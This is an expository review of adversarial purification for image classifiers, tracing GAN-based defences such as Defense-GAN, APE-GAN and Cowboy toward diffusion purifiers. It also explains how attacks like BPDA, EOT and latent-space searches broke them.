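# Purifying adversarial images with generative models, from GANs to diffusion models

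## What it means to purify an adversarial image

Adversarial purification defends an image classifier by using a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images of some kind look like, to restore each image before the classifier receives it. The restoration is meant to remove whatever an attacker has added. Two kinds of generative model have dominated the work. The purifiers of 2017 and 2018, including Defense-GAN, used generative adversarial networks (GANs), and most later ones, starting with DiffPure in 2022, have used diffusion models. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper on a diffusion purifier, attributes the change to the limited image quality of GANs and their weakness against attackers who adapted to the defence.

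An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. People usually cannot see the change, but it almost always fools an ordinary classifier. In one comparison in *TARO* (2026), a paper on diffusion purifiers, an undefended network classifies 94.78% of normal test photographs correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

### Budgets, attackers and accuracy

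A digital image is a list of values, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far an attacker may move these values, and the limit depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a pixel's red value from 120 to anything between 112 and 128, and can also change every other value in the image by up to 8. (Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write this budget as 0.031.) An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes across the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. With ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can change one value by half its full range, or all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour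 image by a little over 2/255 each.

In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for large photographs, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for small images. They concede that resisting changes within these budgets is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A real attacker need not stay within a limit on either norm.

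Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence, including their weights. For defences that use randomness, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values the defender will draw. A black-box attacker lacks some or all of this knowledge, and which part varies between papers. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence after the whole defence, including the purifier, has been specified.

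Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images that no permitted perturbation can cause the system to misclassify, but computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of any useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of these images, so every robust accuracy obtained this way is an upper estimate that a better attack can lower.

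The same few datasets recur in this research. MNIST has greyscale 28×28 images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST has images of clothing in the same format. CIFAR-10 has 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled for attributes like smiling, and CelebA-HQ is a smaller, high-resolution version. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Scores on one dataset do not carry over to another. Athalye and colleagues regard MNIST as a much easier task than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet as a much harder task than CIFAR-10.

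### A purifier in front of an unchanged classifier

The defended system computes f(g(x)), where the purifier g processes the image x and the classifier f then labels the result. The purifier must keep a normal image close enough to the original for f to recognise it, but change an attacked image enough to destroy the perturbation. Since g is applied without a label showing whether the image was attacked, heavy restoration tends to reduce standard accuracy, and light restoration tends to leave enough of the perturbation for the attack to succeed.

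The main alternative, adversarial training, leaves the image alone and changes f. During training, an attack searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the classifier's error on each image, and the weights are then adjusted so that the classifier gets the perturbed image right. When Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from a single 2018 conference, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 47% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, while most of the others collapsed. But adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. The adversarially trained networks in the *TARO* comparison reach robust accuracies of about 65 to 66%, but their standard accuracy of 87.5 to 88.6% is about six or seven points below that of the undefended network. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations also gives only limited protection against other types of perturbation.

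Purification could avoid both problems. Training the purifier g requires only normal images, without a classifier or an attack. In principle, then, the same g can purify inputs for any classifier that handles the same kind of image, and it won't have overfitted to a particular attack. The classifier f doesn't need retraining either.

An old objection to this is that f(g(x)) is itself a classifier, only a bigger one, and an attacker who knows both f and g can treat it as one. As long as it makes mistakes that a person would not, it has adversarial examples. Purification can make them rarer or harder to find, and which of these it does matters a great deal.

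A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, as Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) describe in *Generative Models for Security*. The generator G turns a latent code z, a short vector of random numbers, into an image G(z), and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real training data. Each network's output is used to train the other. To purify an image with a GAN, one searches for a latent code whose generated image matches the input (a search called GAN inversion) and gives G(z) to the classifier instead of the original. The generator may not be able to produce a good match. Bauer and Bindschaedler note that GANs are hard to train and can suffer "mode collapse", in which the generator produces a few convincing kinds of sample and leaves out the rest of the data.

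Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to real images, at levels from barely visible to total, and teaching a network to estimate and remove it. The network's noise estimate is equivalent to the score function, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The network generates a new image by starting from pure noise and denoising it step by step. A purifier instead starts from the suspect image, noises it part of the way, to a diffusion timestep t*, and then denoises it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffPure as a short pass of this kind. The added noise should mask the perturbation while leaving the object visible. Each run usually draws fresh noise, so the same input produces a slightly different output every time.

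The earlier, simpler restorers were autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a compact code and rebuild it. A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild clean images from noisy ones. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that a denoising autoencoder trained without adversarial examples could cut error on adversarial MNIST digits from nearly 100% to between 5 and 12%. But they could fool the autoencoder and classifier together with smaller perturbations than the classifier alone had required. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined a detector, which rejects images that an autoencoder rebuilds badly, with a "reformer", which passes the rest through an autoencoder before they reach an unchanged classifier. Both learned from normal images only. If rejected attacks count as successes, MagNet handled more than 99%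 of adversarial examples for nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and more than 75% for every attack on CIFAR-10, provided that the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. A white-box attack on the reformer succeeded every time. Meng and Chen responded by picking one of eight autoencoders at random, which restored accuracy to about 80% against an attacker who could not predict the choice. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained their own autoencoders and built adversarial examples against them. These examples also fooled the defender's autoencoders in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, with only modestly larger perturbations than an undefended classifier needed.

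### Why a robust accuracy is only as good as the attack behind it

MagNet's scores fell because the attack changed while the defence stayed the same. Understanding how a purifier can score well and still be weak requires a rough knowledge of what an attack does.

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, which gives the direction to change each value in the image to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common method, repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and, if the image is then outside the budget, moves it back inside. In gradient masking, the gradient is zero, wrong or mostly noise, so the search fails and the image is counted as a success for the defence, even though adversarial examples still exist.

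A purifier for a one-pixel image is enough to show it. Suppose that f labels pixels below 128 "dark" and the others "light", with a score for "light" that rises smoothly with brightness. The purifier g rounds each pixel to the nearest of four levels: 0, 85, 170 and 255. The image is a dark pixel of value 124, and the budget is 8. Without the purifier the attack is trivial, since the gradient points upwards and 132 counts as light. With the purifier, 124 becomes 85, and so do 123 and 125. Tiny changes to the input make no difference to the output, the gradient of f(g(x)) is exactly zero, and PGD never leaves the starting point. Robust accuracy: 100%. Yet 132 is still within the budget, g rounds it to 170, and f calls it light. The same adversarial example works as before. (The purifier has even made things worse in one respect, by turning a change of 8 into a change of 85.)

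Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, but replaces it with a simple differentiable function when computing the gradient. If g(x) is close to x, the replacement can be the identity function, which treats the purifier as if it did nothing. In the example, the attacker computes the gradient of f at 85, sees that it is positive, and increases the original pixel value until it crosses the rounding boundary. Rounding pixel values was one of five image transformations that another group had tested as defences on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five, reducing accuracy under the strongest to 0%.

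Randomness causes a different difficulty for the attacker. If a purifier draws new noise on every run, the gradient from one run may not help against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many runs on the same image, so that the attacker optimises against the purifier's typical behaviour. One 2018 defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they judged an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. EOT is easy to combine with BPDA. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes its own purifier, tests randomised defences by averaging several independent purifications at each BPDA step.

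BPDA can make a defence look stronger than it is, because its gradient is only as good as the stand-in. The identity function approximates rounding much better than it approximates a procedure that partly obscures an image with noise and then regenerates it. A full-gradient attack instead differentiates through the actual purifier. The main obstacle is memory, because the standard way of computing a gradient stores the intermediate results of every step, and an iterative purifier may run a large network many times. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) avoids this problem with checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results when they are needed instead of storing them all, so memory use does not grow with the number of purification steps. The paper warns that robustness figures from attacks without exact gradients may reflect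 the limits of the test.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should succeed every time, since it could replace the whole image. A black-box attack should not outperform a white-box one. If either expectation fails, the likely cause is a broken attack rather than a strong defence. These checks catch many problems, but passing them doesn't prove that a defence is strong, and they depend on researchers wanting to find fault with their own work.

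Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a standard test made up of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become the minimal test for any new defence, and did not present it as the ultimate attack.

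Robust accuracy is awkward to measure for purifiers. RobustBench, which ranks classifiers by AutoAttack, excludes defences that have zero gradients, involve randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each image, because Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that measures them reliably. This rules out GAN purifiers that search for a latent code, which requires an optimisation loop, and diffusion purifiers that draw fresh noise, which makes them random. Randomness also changes what robust accuracy means, since the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and one that found PGD with EOT more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare purification with adversarial training, so that both kinds of defence face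 the same attack.

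## GAN purifiers: replacing the image with one the generator can produce

A GAN purifier replaces its input with the most similar image that its generator G can produce. This replacement is a projection onto the range of G, which is the set of images G can produce, one for each latent code z.

The argument that this protects a classifier has four premises:

1. Clean images lie close to the generator's range.
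2. Adversarial images lie further away from it.
3. Projecting an adversarial image onto the range gives something close to the clean original.
4. The classifier is right about images in the range.

None of these assumptions depends on how the attacker made the perturbation, so if they all hold, the purifier should also work against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Why adversarial images should lie off the range

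*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) gives the geometric intuition. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel values (the image manifold), but a perturbation can point in any direction in that space. Most directions lead off the manifold, into regions where the classifier has had no training data and may behave unpredictably.

The face generator in their experiments turns 128 numbers into a 64×64 colour image, which has 12,288 values. Near any one image, the images it can produce form a roughly flat 128-dimensional surface in a 12,288-dimensional space. Random noise is spread evenly over all directions on average, so projecting it onto the surface keeps about 128/12,288, or 1%, of its squared length, which is about a tenth of its length.

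An adversarial perturbation isn't random, though, and an attacker who knows the generator can choose one that points along the surface. If a clean image lies at distance d from the range and the perturbation has length p, the nearest image in the range to the attacked input can be as far as d + 2p from the clean image, while the attacked input is only p away. Whether projection helps therefore depends on the directions of real attacks.

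*PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2018) was one of two studies from the same period that found that common attacks push images off the manifold. It used a different type of generative model, which assigns each image an explicit probability, and found adversarial examples mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution, regardless of the attack or classifier.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018) uses a GAN's discriminator, which learns to give real images high scores. Santhanam and Grnarova scored images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) before and after five attacks. The attacked images consistently scored lower, and the attacks that did the most damage to the classifier tended to produce the lowest scores, although the discriminator had never seen an adversarial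 example. A high score is weaker evidence that an image is clean, because the discriminator also gave high scores to regions that contained no data in a toy example with two clusters of points, and because none of the five attacks tried to keep the score high.

### How Defense-GAN works

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, turned this argument into a working defence. They first train a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's own training images, without labels or adversarial examples. The discriminator D in an ordinary GAN outputs the probability that an image is real. In a Wasserstein GAN it outputs a score that need not be a probability, and the two networks compete over this quantity:

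average of D(x) over real images − average of D(G(z)) over generated images

Training the discriminator widens the gap, and training the generator narrows it. Samangouei and colleagues chose this version because its training is more stable.

To purify an image x, they freeze G and look for the latent code that minimises ||G(z) − x||², the squared distance between the generated image and the input:

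1. Draw R random latent codes as starting points.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent, each of which changes z a little so that G(z) resembles x more closely.
3. Keep the code z* with the smallest distance and give G(z*) to the classifier.

Most of the experiments use R = 10 searches of L = 200 gradient steps each, so each image needs 2,000 steps, although the searches can run in parallel.

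The classifier can learn from the original training images or from the generator's reconstructions of them. Samangouei and colleagues tried both, but their white-box results come from classifiers trained on reconstructions, so the classifier in those tests was not strictly unchanged. In theory the choice shouldn't matter, because the two training sets are almost the same if G reproduces clean images accurately.

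The theory comes from Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*. Let G_t be the generator after t steps of training. They prove that, as t grows, the average over clean images x of

min over z of ||G_t(z) − x||

tends to zero. In other words, the generator eventually has an almost perfect match for a typical clean image. The proof relies on an earlier result that, under ideal training, the distribution of generated images converges to that of real ones. Wherever real images are reasonably common, the generator can then produce them exactly, and the remaining regions contribute as little as one likes to the average.

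"Ideal training" here means that both networks are large enough to represent the data, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, every update improves the generator, and the images come from a continuous distribution over a bounded region. Kabkab and colleagues concede that these conditions may be too strict in practice, since it may be numerically infeasible to bring the discriminator to its optimum each time. The proof also assumes that generated images have a probability density over all of pixel space. Images made from a short latent code have no such density because they lie on a surface with no volume, so the theorem fits poorly with the thin-manifold picture that makes projection attractive.

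Real GANs can also fall short in more ordinary ways. Bauer and Bindschaedler point out that the generator and discriminator must learn at a similar pace, or the gradients fade until neither can improve. A generator that misses part of the data because of mode collapse can't closely match images from that part. Even if the generator can produce a good match, gradient descent may not find it.

The theorem covers only clean images. For adversarial images, Samangouei and colleagues hypothesize that the perturbation follows a different distribution from the training images, so the generator should not reproduce it.

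One of the paper's own comparisons tests the claim about clean images. With L = 200 and R = 10, a classifier trained on reconstructions correctly labels 98.6% of unattacked MNIST digits after purification, compared with 97.1% for one trained on originals. On Fashion-MNIST the figures are 91.5% and 83.7%. The reconstructions of clothing evidently differ enough from the originals to reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained on originals.

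### What the original experiments found

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifier architectures, labelled A to D, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against three white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. RAND+FGSM takes a small random step before the FGSM step. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) optimises the perturbation, trading off its size against its success in changing the label.

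The FGSM attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so it could change each pixel by up to about 77 of the 255 brightness levels, far more than the 8 now usual for small photographs. Samangouei and colleagues remark that people also find Fashion-MNIST images hard to classify at this level of noise. The two baselines were the autoencoder defence MagNet and adversarial training on FGSM examples.

They also tested gender classification on CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels, with only two random starts per image. For classifier A, accuracy under white-box attack was as follows:

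| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.217 | 0.988 | 0.191 | 0.651 |
| MNIST | RAND+FGSM | 0.179 | 0.988 | 0.171 | 0.774 |
| MNIST | CW | 0.141 | 0.989 | 0.038 | 0.077 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 0.102 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.797 |
| CelebA | FGSM | 0.087 | 0.926 | 0.099 | 0.123 |
| CelebA | CW | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.099 | 0.569 |

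On MNIST, classifier A has an accuracy of 0.997 without an attack or a defence, and with Defense-GAN it loses less than one percentage point under any of the three attacks. Accuracy is lower on CelebA, which is a harder task, but Defense-GAN still raises the four classifiers' accuracy under CW from between 0.04 and 0.07 to between 0.75 and 0.82.

The adversarial training in this comparison was weak. It used only single-step FGSM examples and collapsed under CW, which works differently. Classifiers trained against a strong iterative attack would have been a more demanding baseline.

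In the black-box tests, the attacker cannot see the classifier or the purifier. The attacker starts with 150 images, creates more, queries the target for labels, trains a substitute classifier on the labeled images, and uses FGSM on the substitute to craft adversarial images. Across eight pairings of classifier and substitute on MNIST, Defense-GAN's accuracy stays between 0.88 and 0.94. MagNet's ranges from 0.46 to 0.76, and adversarial training's from 0.11 to 0.98.

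Adversarial training beats Defense-GAN in four of the eight pairings on MNIST and six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST, where Defense-GAN's accuracy is only 0.37 to 0.61. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* accordingly describes Defense-GAN as more stable in this setting but not always more robust.

Oddly, white-box FGSM did less damage than black-box FGSM. For classifier A, with the same FGSM budget and the same L and R, Defense-GAN scores 0.988 on MNIST against the white-box attack and 0.91 to 0.93 against the black-box attack. The gap is larger on Fashion-MNIST, where the scores are 0.879 and 0.48 to 0.59. The other three classifiers show the same pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this as a sign of gradient masking, and it suggests that the white-box attacks used poor gradients. The black-box figures are probably the better guide to Defense-GAN's robustness.

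### More starts, longer searches

The choice of L and R has a large effect. Samangouei and colleagues measured it with another classifier, F, under the black-box attack. With L = 100 and a single random start, the system labels only 70% of unattacked MNIST digits correctly. The distance that the search minimises has many local minima, so gradient descent often stops at a code whose image matches the input poorly and may even show a different digit.

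With more starts, at least one search is more likely to end near the right image. Standard accuracy rises to 95% with five starts, 98% with ten and 99.7% with twenty. Robust accuracy rises from 53% with one start to 95% with twenty, so with a single start, failed searches lower accuracy more than the attack does.

Longer searches also help with clean images. With ten starts, standard accuracy on MNIST rises from 92.7% at L = 25 to 99.6% at L = 1,600. Under attack, however, accuracy climbs from 80% at L = 25 to about 93% at L = 400 to 800, and then drops to 91% at L = 1,600. The search is trying to match its input, and the input includes the perturbation. Once it has the general shape of the digit right, the only way to reduce the distance further is to fit finer details, and some of these are the attacker's. (Fashion-MNIST shows no clear peak, only fluctuation between 51% and 55% from L =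 200 upwards.)

This makes two of the premises conflict, because a generator and a search good enough to reproduce every detail of a clean image can also reproduce more of a perturbation. The best point to stop the search depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues admit that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack in advance.

Ilyas and colleagues faced the same problem on ImageNet, where they had no good pretrained generator. They instead fitted the weights of an untrained convolutional network to each incoming image, stopping before the network reproduced the noise. They tested this "deep image prior" on 1,000 photographs, using an iterative version of FGSM aimed at the unprotected classifier. It raised accuracy under attack from 5% to 49% at the smallest perturbation budget and from 1% to 30% at the largest. At the largest budget they had to stop after 100 steps,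 because longer runs also rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping that early lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs from 71% to 35%.

### Using the leftover distance to detect attacks

G(z*) rarely matches the input exactly, even when the search works well. If adversarial images lie further from the generator's range than clean ones, the remaining distance ||G(z*) − x||² can also be used to detect attacks. Samangouei and colleagues treat any image whose distance exceeds a set threshold as attacked, and Ilyas and colleagues use the same rule to reject inputs as "unnatural".

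On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the test separates clean images from FGSM examples well when L and R are large. The number of random starts matters most, because if the search fails on a clean image, the distance stays large and the test wrongly flags the image as adversarial.

Small perturbations are much harder to detect because a perturbation of length p can change an image's true distance from the generator's range by at most p. A small change is easily lost in the ordinary variation between clean images. Samangouei and colleagues found that at very small ε they could not detect attacks without accepting many false alarms. They argue that an attack's strength is best judged at low ε, since large perturbations are easy to notice, but their detector tends to miss low-ε attacks.

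### Why the search loop seemed to stop gradient attacks

MagNet's autoencoder is an ordinary network, and a white-box attacker can follow gradients straight through it. Defense-GAN puts an optimisation loop in the way. From a starting code z₀ and with step size η, the loop computes

z₁ = z₀ − η∇||G(z₀) − x||²

z₂ = z₁ − η∇||G(z₁) − x||²

and so on, up to step L, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the latent code. The input x affects every line twice, once directly and once through the previous code. To find out how a change in x changes the final image, an attacker must "unroll" the loop and apply the chain rule back through all L steps, with second derivatives of the generator at each one. Samangouei and colleagues argue that this becomes prohibitive when L is large. They also gave their white-box attacker the random starting codes, and report that withholding them made little difference.

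The evidence is that classifier A scores 0.947 under white-box FGSM at L = 25 and 0.988 at L = 200. But short searches also produce worse reconstructions. Classifier F scores only 0.927 at L = 25 even without an attack, so the improvement at L = 200 could come from better reconstruction alone.

Ilyas and colleagues tried harder to get past their purifier's loop. The loop typically runs for more than 2,000 steps, and they could not make an unrolled attack work. They then trained a substitute classifier on the outputs of the whole protected system, with help from the real classifier's gradients. They also trained a differentiable network to imitate the projection step, so that they could attack the imitation instead. Adversarial examples that fooled these substitutes mostly failed against the real system.

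This only affects how hard adversarial examples are to find, so a way to obtain the gradient with less computation would remove the protection. Chen et al. (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-Based Defenses and Beyond*, found such a method by treating the purifier's search as a dynamical system and tracing its path backwards.

### APE-GAN and other early GAN purifiers

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) restores an attacked image in a single pass, without searching for a latent code. Its generator takes the image itself as input, shrinks it through a few convolutional layers, and builds a restored version. The generator is trained on pairs of clean images and FGSM examples made from them. The loss is a weighted sum of the pixel-by-pixel squared error (weight 0.7) and a term that rewards the generator for fooling a discriminator trained to tell restored images from clean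 ones (weight 0.3).

APE-GAN cuts the classifier's error rate under FGSM from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST, from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet. Without a defence, the ℓ2 version of CW causes errors on essentially every image. With APE-GAN, the error rate under this attack is 1.5% on MNIST, 30.5% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on ImageNet. On clean images, APE-GAN raises the error rate by only 0.4 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on ImageNet.

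These tests were easy because none of the attacks accounted for the purifier. Shen and colleagues call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Some of the perturbations were also fragile. As they ran it, CW stops when an image is barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so almost any alteration may push it back. They had to store their adversarial images as floating-point numbers because rounding to 256 levels, as in an ordinary image file, degraded them.

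A purifier trained on attacked images also depends on the attack used in training. The MNIST version was trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, and its error rate rises from 2.8% to 21.0% when the budget increases to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training has a lower error rate than APE-GAN under FGSM at the training budget (12.2% against 26.4%). Combining the two defences helps most against an attack that neither has trained on. Under a two-step version of FGSM on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone has an error rate of 72.6%, and adding APE-GAN reduces it to 26.5%.

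Santhanam and Grnarova's purifier, Cowboy, keeps Defense-GAN's search but changes what it minimises:

||G(z) − x||² / 2σ² − log D(G(z))

The first term keeps the result close to the input, and the second favours images that the discriminator scores as real. A larger σ gives more weight to realism. This should make long searches less likely to copy the perturbation, because copying it ought to lower the discriminator's score.

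Santhanam and Grnarova compared Cowboy with their own runs of Defense-GAN on four datasets under five attacks. Cowboy was more accurate in 18 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other two. Under PGD, the unprotected classifier scored 2% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. Defense-GAN raised this to 74% and 47%, and Cowboy to 81% and 53%.

Their other results are much less encouraging for both methods. Under the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, Defense-GAN reaches 12% accuracy on MNIST and Cowboy 15%, even though the attack targeted only the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues had not tested iterative FGSM. The GAN may partly explain the low accuracy, since Santhanam and Grnarova trained theirs for only 2,000 steps on MNIST and did no tuning. Under one of the weaker attacks on Fashion-MNIST, Cowboy lowered accuracy from 50% to 34%.

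Ilyas and colleagues independently developed almost the same method as Defense-GAN and called it Invert-and-Classify. In tests on CelebA gender classification, where the attacks again targeted the unprotected classifier, it raises accuracy from 0% to 77% under the ℓ2 version of CW and from 1% to 82% under FGSM with the smallest perturbation budget they tested. Accuracy on clean faces falls from 97% to 84%, so against the weaker attacks most of the loss comes from replacing the face with a generated one, and very little comes from the perturbation.

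They also tested whether the classifier is right about images in the generator's range, which the other early papers mostly assumed. They searched the latent space, rather than perturbing a photograph, for two codes z and z' whose images G(z) and G(z') are nearly identical but receive very different outputs from the classifier. The classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit. Projection offers no obvious protection against such images, since they are already in the range.

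Many of these faces mixed features of both sexes, and some were ambiguous to people, but the classifier still labeled them confidently, and a tiny change flipped the label. Adversarial training on such pairs reduced the share that the classifier labeled differently to 22% in a new search, without lowering its 97% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

When Ilyas and colleagues passed the original pairs through the complete system, both images in each pair received the same label. Gradient descent did not recover the codes z and z' exactly, and its small errors moved the images away from the points where the classifier failed. They wrote that they would not want to rely on this accidental noise for the defence's security.

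## Why GAN purifiers failed against attackers who knew about them

The pairs of faces that Ilyas and colleagues found lead to the most serious objection to GAN purifiers. Projection only moves an image onto the generator's range. If an attacker submits an image that is already in the range and the classifier gets it wrong, even a perfect projection leaves it unchanged. The argument for GAN purifiers therefore depends on the classifier being right about images in the range, however accurate the projection is. The distance between the image and its projection doesn't reveal the attack either, because it is zero, which is lower than for almost any real photograph.

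### Adversarial examples that the generator can produce

Athalye and colleagues searched for such images on MNIST. They already distrusted the accuracies of around 99% that Samangouei and colleagues had reported on that dataset. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed, but the CW attack in those tests had no limit and fooled the most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%. Athalye and colleagues therefore suspected that unrolling the search loop had ruined the gradients.

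They avoided the loop altogether. The nearest generated image to a generated image is itself, so an ideal purifier g satisfies

g(G(z)) = G(z), and therefore f(g(G(z))) = f(G(z)),

for every latent code z. The purifier drops out of the calculation. The attacker starts from the code whose image best matches a test digit, then adjusts the code until the classifier makes a mistake, while keeping the generated image as close to the digit as possible. Each gradient passes through the generator once, instead of through hundreds of search steps.

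This produced an adversarial example every time, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. (These figures are ℓ2 distances divided by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. With pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, the undivided distances are about 2.1 and 1.45.) An ideal version of Defense-GAN would therefore give some protection, because the attacker would need perturbations more than 40% larger, but its robust accuracy would be 0% if the size of the perturbation were unlimited.

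### Why an imperfect search helped the defence

The same digits failed to fool the real Defense-GAN because its projection was inaccurate, although the defence's rationale was that projection is accurate. As with the pairs of faces, the search did not recover the attacker's code exactly, so it returned a slightly different image. The attack had kept each perturbation as small as it could, so the digits probably lay just beyond the classifier's decision boundary, and a slight shift was enough to bring many of them back.

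Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 55%, at a maximum normalised distortion of 0.0051 for the successful attacks. They presented this as a partial result, and the system was the only one of the seven gradient-masking defences in their study that they did not fully circumvent.

The distortion budget is also large. A normalised distortion of 0.0051 is an ordinary ℓ2 distance of 4.0, enough to change every pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness levels or to turn 16 black pixels white. That is nearly three times the average distance needed to fool the undefended classifier. This doesn't make the test unfair, because the FGSM attacks in the original paper could move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.4. Accuracy could well be higher than 55% at smaller ℓ2 budgets, such as the 1.5 that other MNIST studies use.

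### Searching over pairs of latent codes

In a 2018 talk, Carlini called a complete break of Defense-GAN an open challenge. Ilyas and colleagues answered it in the 2019 revision of their paper, which lists Jalal as first author. They started from the search for pairs of latent codes, which they call the "overpowered attack" because it gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has.

The reasoning uses the triangle inequality. Suppose that a real image x lies within a distance η of the generated image G(z) that the purifier returns for it. The attacker changes x into x', moving it by at most ε. The purifier rejects anything further than η from the range, so x' must also lie within η of its own purified version, G(z'). Then

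||G(z) − G(z')|| ≤ ||G(z) − x|| + ||x − x'|| + ||x' − G(z')|| ≤ η + ε + η.

An attack within the budget can therefore succeed only if there are two generated images, no more than 2η + ε apart, that the classifier labels differently. This holds even if the search returns poor codes, as long as their images are within η of the input, so it also covers the search inaccuracy that had protected Defense-GAN.

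The converse doesn't hold. A pair can exist without being useful to an attacker, because neither image has to resemble a real photograph. This problem gets worse as the generator's fit gets looser, because the two images can then be farther apart. With ε = 1.5 and η = 1, for instance, they may be 3.5 apart, more than twice as far as the attacker can move an image.

To attack Defense-GAN on real test digits, the attacker can no longer choose both images and must instead find a single latent code whose image is within the budget of a given digit and is misclassified. Athalye and colleagues had done the same. Ilyas and colleagues also made the attack tolerate the defense's inaccurate search. They shifted the generated image by small random amounts and required the classifier to be wrong on average over those shifts. This is EOT with random noise in place of the projection's errors. It pushes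 the image further past the decision boundary, so that it is still misclassified when the search returns a slightly different image.

Accuracy fell to 3% with the same budget of 0.0051 and the same Defense-GAN settings that Athalye and colleagues had used (20,000 search steps from each of 20 random starts). With the original settings of 200 steps and ten starts, it fell to 5%. The shorter search varies more from run to run, so here the attack also tried several noise levels for each digit and kept the best. Repeated attempts against a defence with random behaviour can occasionally succeed by luck, so the 5% may be slightly too low, but luck is very unlikely to explain most of the drop from almost 99%.

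### Training the classifier on the generator's images

Ilyas and colleagues propose fixing the classifier's errors on generated images by training it on such images, a method they call Robust Manifold Defense. They start with an adversarially trained MNIST classifier. The pair search finds 50 pairs of similar digits that the classifier treats differently, and a single weight update penalises the disagreement. Five epochs of ordinary adversarial training follow, and the cycle repeats about ten times.

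Adversarial training has to solve a hard search problem for every image, and searching over latent codes makes that problem smaller because a code has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels. The pairs also give the classifier new examples. Ilyas and colleagues observed that ordinary adversarial training can reach 100% robustness on the training images while staying at about 90% on test images, and they suspect that training on the pairs helps the classifier improve beyond that point.

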